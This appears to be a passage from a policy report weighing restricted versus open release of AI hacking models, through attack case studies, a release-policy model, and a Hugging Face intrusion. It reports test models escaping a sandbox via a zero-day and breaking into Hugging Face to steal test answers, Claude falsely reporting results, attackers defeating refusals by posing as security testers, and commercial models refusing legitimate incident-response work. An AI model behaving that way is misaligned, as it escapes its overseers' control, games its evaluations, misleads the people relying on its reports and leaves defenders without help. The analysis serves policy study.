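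The ideal evidence would show how much a capability helps each type of attacker when it is public and when it isn't. Suppose criminal gangs break into 20 well-patched companies a month using public models, and 50 a month once a Mythos-class model becomes public. If nothing else changed, restriction had been preventing 30 break-ins a month. If intelligence agencies' break-ins rose from 60 to 62 a month over the same period, restriction had been doing little to stop them. An average over all attackers would hide this difference.

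Records of real attacks don't allow a comparison between attackers who have a model and attackers who don't. A new public model reaches most of the world on the same day, so no group of attackers is left without it. Attackers' harnesses, the supply of patches and the number of investigators looking for AI also change in the same months. Bans on particular countries don't create a comparison group either. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control, but Chinese hackers have used Claude anyway. Investigators also often can't tell which model an attacker used, because a victim's logs record the commands but not what wrote them.

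The closest thing to an experiment was a US government order that interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines the order's effect on allied countries. But Fable 5 had blocked most hacking requests from the start, so attackers lost almost no hacking ability, and the number of attacks should have stayed about the same whether or not restriction works.

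### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first well-documented attack in which AI carried out most of the work used a closed model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the group broke into a handful of them.

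The operators chose the targets, and their harness split each attack into small tasks for separate copies of Claude, which mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The tools were mostly free programs that professional security testers also use. Claude sometimes made false claims, such as reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

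The attackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and nobody verified the claim. The verification programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 check this kind of claim, so they would have made the lie less likely to work, although a state can set up a real security company or recruit someone who works at one. Filters on single requests would have helped less, because each small task looked legitimate by itself. The group's sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, exposed it.

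Anthropic could see that pattern only because the group used its service. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the campaign might never have become public. Known cases probably overrepresent closed models, so we can't tell from counting them whether attackers prefer closed or open-weight models.

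### Which models did attackers use in 2026?

The table gives six later cases. The first three come from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes the fourth, which the security company Hunt.io discovered. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) covers the fifth, and JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of an FBI alert, covers the sixth.

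| When | Attackers and targets | Type of model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Spies linked to the Russian state; over 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Closed (Claude) | Stolen mailboxes and over 300,000 identity records |
| Same period | A group in Changsha, China; about 50 organisations | Closed (Claude) | Student data, citizens' records and access to a retailer's systems |
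| Spring 2026 | One French-speaking activist; 42 organisations | Closed (Claude, through stolen keys) | Access to at least 14 of them |
| Discovered in June 2026 | Chinese operators; Asian governments and financial companies | Closed and open-weight (Claude and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | Breaches of government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan |
| July 2026 | Unidentified hackers; Taiwan's government | Unknown | 85 accounts and about 2,500 personnel records |
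| From August 2026 | Many groups using a harness called ARTEX; worldwide | Mostly unknown | Data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, among other thefts |

The activist used only stolen API keys for a month. These are the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Many companies accidentally leave them in public code, and criminals now search for them systematically. The criminal group ShinyHunters stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks don't stop this, because the key's owner has already passed them. Phishing-resistant logins don't help much, since software with a valid key usually doesn't need to log in. An attacker who stole a key from an organisation with access to Mythos could use Mythos until someone noticed, unless the developer also restricts which machines can use the key.

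One Russian-speaking criminal group tried to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing the vendor's keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar methods. It tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model, and all failed. This is the most direct evidence that restriction denied a capability to criminals who wanted it. By contrast, the Discord group that did reach Mythos Preview in April had an insider.

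Most of the attacks on Anthropic's list started with stolen passwords, exposed services, phishing or unpatched devices, but some attackers also used Claude to look for or exploit unknown flaws. The Changsha group had Claude take apart the software in network devices and test exploits on copies in a laboratory, which produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The activist used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, on at least four victims' sites. Both used models available to ordinary customers, so finding and exploiting unknown flaws didn't require access to Mythos.

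#### The attack on Taiwan

The Israeli company Dream reported the Taiwan case on 12 August after recovering 1,395 files from the attackers' workspace. The files recorded twelve waves of attacks over four days in early July, with as many as eight AI agents working at once, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. Some agents checked other agents' findings or looked for new techniques after a failure. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that the attackers also moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

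Dream's files contained the software around the model but did not identify the model. Dream called the attack autonomous, while Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. The ministry also said the agencies had successfully handled the attacks (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the stolen records unless "handled" means the agencies dealt with the intrusion afterwards.

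#### ARTEX

ARTEX shows how far attackers can get by improving the harness. A Chinese security engineer published it in the summer of 2026 as a tool for testing defences. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that ARTEX can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. The FBI found that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

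US officials believe that hackers tied to China probably used ARTEX to breach systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Microsoft has also linked the tool to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-aligned group. Beijing routinely denies such accusations. ARTEX typically tries many exploits for known, unpatched flaws, so these intruders may have needed little of the skill Mythos is famous for.

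The engineer removed the code on 8 October, after learning of the attacks, but copies and a commercial version remained. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) counts 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to security teams, which also use the tool. Some news coverage also overstated the danger of ARTEX. The FBI's alert coincided with failures at Microsoft, American banks and air traffic control, but nobody has found a link between them (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*).

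### How much do models help novices?

Limits on access should matter most for people who couldn't carry out an attack without the model. A trial could test this by giving novices and experts the same target and randomly assigning each person either the restricted model or the best public one. Comparing the restricted model with a search engine instead would exaggerate how much restriction prevents, because attackers already have the public models.

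Such a trial would need many people. Suppose 10% of novices would succeed with the public model and 30% with the restricted one. Researchers would need about 60 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Adding two groups of experts of the same size would bring the total to about 240 people, each of whom might spend days on the task. By the time the results appeared, the public model would probably be out of date.

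Threat reports are a poor substitute. Anthropic concludes from its cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and the FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. But Anthropic selected its most notable cases, and nobody knows what the same people could have done without AI. The activist who broke into 14 organisations also built a custom scanner for finding exposed keys. Two members of the Changsha group were computing undergraduates, and one of them had interned at a security company. These people may be less skilled than state hackers but not novices.

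The attackers used public AI models, which probably helped them work faster and on more targets. Restriction could have prevented only the further help they would have got from Mythos, and their cases contain no information about that.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, rushed to repair two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits using commercial models from OpenAI and Google. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every version from 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected.

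The maintainers reserved catalogue numbers for the flaws on 12 October and published the fixes on 21 October, but word leaked in between. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attack to 17 October. OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, recorded its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fixes came out.

By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). Many people had expected attackers with AI to move faster than the repairs. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and banks in Japan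 went offline.

Part of the difficulty was address randomisation, a common defence that puts a program's memory in unpredictable places, so attackers can't easily know where an exploit should write. The next day VulnCheck demonstrated a way around it, and the operators of a Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, joined the attacks. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that there was still no confirmed break-in. By 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, SC Media UK).

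Later counts include real victims. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and had entered a network connected to the US government. By that evening, the monitoring company GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses. Only two attempts, both from the same address, had succeeded against its vulnerable decoys (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, GreyNoise, 2026).

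#### From disclosure to exploitation

Security companies often measure how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its disclosure. The PHP case shows that this time depends heavily on what counts as exploitation, so a falling average doesn't necessarily mean that AI is speeding attackers up.

| What counts | Date | Days after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded attempt | 17 October | −4 |
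| Way around address randomisation demonstrated | By 23 October | 2 |
| Success against a decoy | By 26 October | 5 |
| Break-in at a real organisation reported | 28 October | 7 |

In an average based on first attempts, PHP would count as a disaster for defenders, but they had a week to patch before the first reported break-in. One case can't show a trend in any of these measures. Even a clear trend wouldn't isolate the effect of restricting models, because public models can speed up exploitation too, as GLM-5.3 did with Mozilla's Firefox fixes.

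The PHP case does fit the view that restriction helps. Attackers learned of the flaws early but were slow to write a working exploit, a skill that developers restrict tightly. But attackers with enough hardware had been able to use the open-weight GLM-5.3 since August, and mass exploitation still didn't follow within a week. The flaws may have been unusually hard to exploit, and rapid patching also left fewer targets. Requests to decoy servers don't reveal whether a model wrote them, so the counts can't show how many attackers used AI.

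### Why haven't attacks been worse?

Some direct evidence supports the idea that restriction held attackers back. The Russian-speaking group failed, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models up to August. Attackers could have used Fable 5 for about two months of that period, so its classifiers may have made it useless to them. They may also have tried it and received answers from Opus 4.8, the model that takes over blocked requests. If Anthropic counts such attempts as misuse of Opus, Fable's absence from its list is weaker evidence than it seems.

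Slow adoption explains more of the record. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber services to the US government, tested 18 American and Chinese models on a realistic company network and scored them from the network's logs. Only a version of Claude Mythos could carry out every stage of an attack, but 17 of the 18 got into the network. Attackers therefore had many models that could have helped with at least part of an intrusion, yet the known cases involve only a few groups.

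Attackers also had little reason to adopt the strongest tools quickly, since old ones still worked. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI-run campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Mosk found that attackers exploited only 1% to 2% of the flaws companies disclosed. A gang that can already break into more companies than it has time to extort gains little from a model that finds new flaws, and more from a harness that runs many attacks at once, which is what ARTEX provides.

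Investigators may also have missed the worst attacks. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI makes Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. Several of the known cases came to light because the attackers were careless. Hunt.io found one on servers that exposed the operators' logs. It found another, described in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, in directories the intruders had left open to the internet. More careful groups would not be found this way. The Russian-linked spies had AI agents rebuild their malware each time a security product detected it, until the product no longer did.

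Some evidence suggests that AI-run attacks are easy to notice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found in March that models tend to be noisy attackers. Joe Lin, whose company Twenty builds offensive tools for the US government, told reporters that ARTEX gives up stealth for speed. But both observations concern tools that people could examine. A state that stole a restricted model could use it without the developer seeing any requests. The Financial Times, citing security reviews, reported in December that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems remain vulnerable to state-backed hackers; Anthropic replied that the reviewers, from RAND, had no access to its systems (AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026)).

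Slow adoption best explains the behavior of most criminals, who keep succeeding with known flaws. It is a less convincing explanation for intelligence agencies, which adopt new tools quickly and are good at hiding their activity. Restriction could still have prevented attacks on well-defended networks, where old flaws and stolen passwords aren't enough.

#### What should happen after open-weight models catch up?

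Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, and Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November 2026. The following months are therefore a rough test of all three explanations.

If restriction had been holding attackers back, attacks that need the restricted skills should become more common. Break-ins at well-patched organisations and exploits for unknown flaws should increase, while attacks with stolen passwords should change little. The increase should appear first among groups that can afford the hardware for such a large model, and later among other attackers.

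If slow adoption is the better explanation, attacks should increase gradually as harnesses improve and more people learn to use them, with no sudden change in November. Most attacks should still exploit known flaws. The spread of ARTEX after 8 October fits this, but the count runs to 24 November and includes the first weeks after K3.1 Pro's launch, so it can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

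If attackers were already using such abilities undetected, the number of reported attacks might not change in November either, but investigators would keep discovering sophisticated intrusions that began before then. Attackers who moved from hosted models to their own machines would also disappear from Anthropic's and OpenAI's records. The two companies would then report fewer cases, while firms that investigate break-ins for victims would find as many as before.

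In early December there was too little data to choose between these predictions. On 5 December the FBI described campaigns under way since at least October but did not say how many incidents there had been. A monthly count of break-ins, recording when each began and whether the attacker used a known or an unknown flaw, would be much more useful than another list of notable cases.

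## When does withholding a model delay attackers more than defenders?

Developers restrict a model to slow attackers down, but the same limits keep it from most network defenders. Restriction therefore improves security only if the delay hinders attackers more than it hinders defenders. Security researchers faced a similar problem long before AI, because publishing a software flaw helps both those who patch it and those who exploit it.

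### Lessons from publishing software flaws

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and money to use it. They gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Defenders' gains also depend on how many people will work on a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

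The case for publication is strong for software flaws. A developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers little protection. The case is much weaker for physical locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, so publication gave burglars a method that most building owners could not cheaply defend against.

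Even for software, publishing a flaw immediately would expose users before a patch existed. In *Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure* (2008), which Commey cites, Arora, Telang and Xu derive the best delay between finding a flaw and publishing it. If the delay is too short, the vendor cannot finish the patch, but if it is too long, attackers may find the flaw themselves while users don't know they are at risk. Giving a restricted model to defenders first involves the same trade-off, except that the defenders must find and fix flaws before attackers get a substitute for the model.

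Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the lessons of software disclosure apply to AI. In 2019, several teams used arguments from computer security to justify publishing models similar to GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 partly to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. That delay gives developers time to patch many software flaws, but no similar fix can protect the public from convincing fake text.

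A hacking model is closer to the software case, since maintainers can patch the flaws it finds. If someone publishes the missing length check in CalRead, the imaginary calendar code, its maintainers have only one flaw to fix. But if someone publishes a model that can find such mistakes, they have to fix every flaw in CalRead that it could find, while every other project's maintainers have to do the same for their own code.

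Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what the whole field should decide. This rule stops two developers from each citing the other's release to justify its own, but it helps less when a rival will publish regardless.

How much a release matters also depends on what attackers could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define marginal risk as the misuse that open models add beyond what closed models or older tools such as web search already allow. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, bioweapons and cyberattacks, and found that past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk in most cases.

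In 2024, two years before Mythos Preview, they considered the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding low, and they expected such judgments to change as models and defences improved. Their definition of marginal risk is still useful, but the marginal risk of one model can differ greatly between skilled and unskilled attackers.

### Commey's model of who waits longest

Commey models a laboratory that has already built a dual-use AI system and must decide how to release it. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory refuses them access. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money, and they become more numerous as public access gets easier. Defenders are scattered across many organisations and volunteer projects, and each additional one may protect software that the others never look at.

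The laboratory chooses among four policies:

| Policy | Who gets the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Approved users of a hosted service, indefinitely | Many defenders are left out |
| Defender-first access | Selected defenders, then everyone after a set period | The period may end before defenders have deployed anything |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone at once, with refusals built in | Skilled attackers can remove the refusals |
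| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone at once, with few refusals | Nothing deters casual misuse |

Under Commey's defender-first policy, the laboratory eventually publishes the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the weights of their restricted hacking models by December 2026, so their programmes are closer to controlled access with a growing list of users.

While a model is restricted, skilled attackers and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey describes this wait by a yearly rate, and the average wait in years is one divided by that rate. The rates for independent routes to a substitute add together. Suppose theft would take an attacker four years on average (a rate of 0.25), distillation two years (0.5) and waiting for a rival's release five years (0.2). The combined rate is 0.95, so the attacker waits about 1.05 years on average for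 the first route to succeed.

Commey happens to use 0.95 as the illustrative rate for skilled attackers, and 0.70 for defenders, who therefore wait about 1.43 years. To compare the groups, the model adds up the time each spends with the capability, giving later years less weight. If *s* is a group's rate and *r* is the discount rate, the total is

*s* / (*r*(*s* + *r*)).

With *r* at 0.35, each year counts for about 70% as much as the year before. Under restriction, skilled attackers get 2.09 discounted years with the capability and defenders get 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86, so restriction reduces the total by 0.77 for skilled attackers and 0.95 for defenders.

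A group's total access always rises with the rate at which it finds substitutes, so restriction gives skilled attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In that case, restriction still delays the attackers, but it delays the defenders more.

### Why faster attackers do not settle the question

Commey's figures imply that after one year of restriction, 39% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute for the model. Restriction would therefore hold back a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers. Including opportunistic attackers can easily reverse this conclusion, because they have almost no other way to get the capability and nearly all of them would still lack it.

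If a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in skilled attackers' hands, defenders have an advantage of 0.11. That small advantage disappears if opportunistic attackers, as a group, do more than about 11% as much harm per unit of capability as skilled attackers do.

One side may also benefit more from the same model. In one of Commey's examples, skilled attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but benefit five times as much from the model. Releasing it then adds 0.68 to the attackers' capability and 0.61 to the defenders'. Commey also counts a separate one-time loss from release, because a published model can't be withdrawn.

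A simpler version of the model combines these considerations. Suppose first that skilled attackers could never get a substitute, so restriction stopped them completely. Release would then do some net harm, after subtracting its benefits to defenders and other users. Let *k* be that net harm as a fraction of all the harm skilled attackers could do with permanent access.

In reality, attackers eventually find substitutes, so under restriction they would still cause a fraction *s*/(*s* + *r*) of that harm. Release is the better policy when this fraction exceeds *k*. If *k* is 0.6, that happens when attackers take less than about 23 months on average to find a substitute. If *k* is 0.9, the threshold is about four months.

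If *k* is 1 or more, perhaps because there are many opportunistic attackers, release is worse than restriction no matter how soon skilled attackers would get the capability anyway. But if the benefits of wide access are large enough, release is better even when restriction would have stopped every skilled attacker.

### The chance of a useful head start

Under defender-first access, selected defenders get the model immediately but are protected only once they deploy a defense, such as a patch. They must do this before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the restricted period ends.

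Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy, *s* the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *t* the length of the restricted period in years. The chance that neither side has finished by some moment *u* is exp(−(*m* + *s*)*u*), where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance that defenders finish in the next instant is *m* times the length of that instant. Adding up these chances from the start of the period to its end gives

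*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the period never ended, and the second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the period ends.

Suppose the restricted period lasts six months (*t* = 0.5) and attackers need six months on average to find a substitute (*s* = 2). If defenders need about five months on average to deploy (*m* = 2.5), they finish first about 50% of the time. Attackers finish first about 40% of the time, and in the remaining cases neither side finishes within the six months. If defenders need a year on average (*m* = 1), their chance of finishing first falls to about 26%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either rate.

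A developer could try to improve the odds by extending the restricted period or by helping defenders deploy faster:

| Defenders' average time to deploy at first | Six-month period | One-year period | Six-month period, defenders twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | 50% | 55% | 69% |
| 12 months | 26% | 32% | 43% |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps far more than doubling the period of exclusive access, because attackers keep looking for substitutes throughout that period. Commey gives an extreme case in which defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A year of exclusive access succeeds only 11% of the time in that case, and even an unlimited period would hardly improve on that. For a developer in this position, funding triage and patching would probably improve security more than another few months of exclusive access.

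The formula assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later one, which may not be true of open-weight models. A leak can happen that early, as it did when the Discord group got access to Mythos Preview, but a rival usually needs months to train a comparable model. If attackers' only option were to wait exactly six months for an open-weight model, defenders would succeed 71% of the time in the faster case and 39% in the slower one.

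The same assumption is too favorable to defenders, because it gives them some chance of installing a patch on the first day. Commey's formula also treats all the selected defenders as a single deployment and leaves out faulty patches, leaks from approved users, and the clues that patches give to attackers. The formula is mainly useful for showing that we can tell little about the value of a restricted period from its length unless we also know how quickly defenders deploy patches.

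### Which release policy comes out best?

Commey compares all four policies using a fuller version of the model, in which a large gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities does disproportionate harm. With the paper's illustrative inputs, defender-first access lasting 1.72 years performs best, narrowly ahead of immediate release of safeguarded weights.

Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Neither this model nor the one in *The Oracle's Gambit*, which gave about 168 days, had measurements for its main inputs, so a developer could not use either figure to set a release date.

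Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and counted how often each policy produced the best result for society. Commey repeated the test with narrower and wider input ranges to see how much the choice of ranges mattered.

| Policy | Narrow ranges | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Most often the best | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first access | Less often than safeguarded weights | 31.3% | About 24% |
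| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages show the share of the combinations Commey tested that favours each policy, not the probability that a policy is right. They depend heavily on the ranges tested. Controlled access rarely comes first under the narrow ranges but is nearly tied for the most wins under the wide ones. Defender-first access came first in 642 combinations, but 118 of those were close to ties.

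The amount of opportunistic misuse affected how often controlled access won much more than the speed at which skilled attackers found substitutes, though the latter dominates public debate. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% with the most. It won 25.3% of the time when skilled attackers found substitutes slowly and 12.9% when they found them quickly. Analysts deciding whether to restrict a model should therefore study unskilled attackers at least as closely as China's progress.

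Safeguarded open weights did best when wide participation made defence much more productive. Their share rose from 26.8% where participation helped defence least to 60.4% where it helped most. The safeguards can be worth having even though skilled attackers remove them, because they still deter casual attackers. In Commey's illustrative figures, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective.

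The results also favour openness partly because of what the model assumes. Commey assumes that the more open a policy is, the larger its general benefits, such as privacy, competition and independence from a single supplier, and calls this the model's most consequential structural assumption. Controlled access came out best 31.5% of the time when these benefits were small and 6.5% when they were large. Someone who doubts that open weights bring such benefits has little reason to accept that safeguarded weights are usually best.

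Six of the quantities that the model needs remain unmeasured:

- how long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different defenders take to get one that they may legally use, and at what cost
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much additional defence comes from wider participation, and whether a given capability is cheaper to use for attack or for protection
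- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive data can stay with the defender.

The measured lag of open-weight models covers only one of the attackers' routes to the capabilities, and Mosk's counts of disclosed flaws do not show when users were protected.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while it was investigating a real attack. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's models.

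OpenAI had been testing how well the models could write exploits, with their refusals reduced and the usual classifiers switched off. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models used a zero-day vulnerability to get from the test environment to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026).

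The intruders got in through a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's machines run their code. Over a weekend, they collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal server clusters. Hugging Face's detection system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion.

The company wanted AI agents to work out what the intruders had done by reading the complete log of their actions. It first tried closed models through commercial APIs. Such a log is full of attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

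Hugging Face's team switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that agents using the model reconstructed the timeline of the attack, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours, when this work would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send any of those credentials outside the company.

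This is good evidence that safeguards on public models can obstruct urgent defensive work. It is much weaker evidence that restriction delays defenders more than attackers, because the intruders were a developer's own models, running without the safeguards that customers face. No decision about public access would have changed that. Commey likewise notes that the case does not show that releasing weights would have prevented the attack.

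Hugging Face also did not report how much time it lost to the refusals or whether the delay let the intruders do more damage. Nobody has published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with an unrestricted closed model on the same log, so a closed model might have done the work faster or better. We also can't tell from a single incident how often safeguards hinder investigators.

The case also did not test tiered access, because Hugging Face was subject to the safeguards meant for the public. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had been running since February, but Hugging Face joined only after the attack. The Record reports that membership lets the company use OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have been able to process the log with a closed model. It would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company, which running a model locally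 avoids.

The timing also helped Hugging Face, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only 23 days before the attack began. If the attack had come in early June, Hugging Face would have had to use an older and probably weaker open-weight model. But reading a log may take a much less capable model than breaking into a well-defended network, so investigators could have an adequate open-weight substitute for a withheld model some time before attackers do.

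Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but did not conclude that providers should remove their safeguards. This advice suits a company with its own servers and AI engineers better than a school or a small hospital. Commey suggests that providers instead lift the blocks for identified investigators, one incident at a time, with isolated workspaces and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Such a system would need its own protection, since an intruder who stole an investigator's login could use it for the next attack.

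SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as seeing "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Sacks also mentioned a developer who reported that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused.

This argument is reasonable for reading logs and fixing bugs, because blocking those tasks inconveniences defenders, while attackers can use the Chinese model, Kimi K3, anyway. It does not extend to writing advanced exploits, at which Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models. As a general rule, it would also make American safeguards only as strict as those of the least cautious capable competitor. American developers would drop another limit each time an open-weight model mastered another task, creating a race to the bottom.

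### The case for broad access

Supporters of broad access argue that a few companies cannot protect everyone's software and should not get to decide who may protect their own. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in OpenAI's statement about the intrusion. An outside maintainer may know a program, a language or a local system that no approved partner has examined.

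Dependence on a provider is itself a risk. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter of 24 July that Microsoft organised, argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI's models had just broken out of a test and into another company, although outsiders did detect that breach. The letter had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Many of them have commercial reasons to support open models. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that run them.

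Defenders can also lose access to a model overnight. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 and the US government's intervention in June were speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to secure AI that nobody else can switch off. For a hospital or a foreign government that relies on a model for its defence, losing it during an attack could be worse than having had a slightly weaker one all along.

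In the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, published *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in Interconnects. Lambert guessed that a model the size of Mythos Preview would need about 100 data-centre chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, so publishing its weights would help the best attackers but not every teenager. Lambert also argued that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them while others kept building them.

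Lambert took a more moderate position than the post's title suggests, welcoming a delay of 6 to 18 months before open models match closed ones and accepting that hacking ability might be a red line for releasing weights. The cost estimate is less reassuring than it was in April, given how cheaply Kimi K3.1 Pro completed attacks on AISI's ranges through a hosted service.

The argument for broad access is strongest when the attackers who matter already have what they need. In Commey's example, a state already has an adequate substitute, so restricting the model takes nothing from that state but leaves domestic defenders without it. Release is better in this case if its benefits to defenders and other users exceed the added opportunistic misuse and the downside of never being able to recall the weights. That still depends on how many unskilled attackers would join in.

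### The case for defender-first access

Supporters of defender-first access argue that an attacker can succeed with one flaw, while defenders have to find many, test a patch for each and get users to install it. If both receive a new model on the same day, the attacker is likely to finish first. OpenAI argues that capable models must help security teams find weaknesses "before attackers do" and repair them at machine speed, and it urges defenders to apply for trusted access. On this view, only early access for approved defenders can make up for their slower work.

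Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, but doubt that limits on models will hold. They expect attackers to use open-weight models, remove the refusals and try thousands of targets at once. Each attempt would cost so little that a few successes would pay for the failures. Small and neglected systems that were never worth a skilled hacker's time would then become profitable to attack.

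Since safeguards cannot prevent this, the four researchers want defenders to master the same techniques first. They propose training AI agents to carry out complete attacks, but only inside closely monitored simulated networks. They would then use the findings in separate agents that can only defend. This would let defenders learn what an attack looks like without releasing an agent that can attack to the public.

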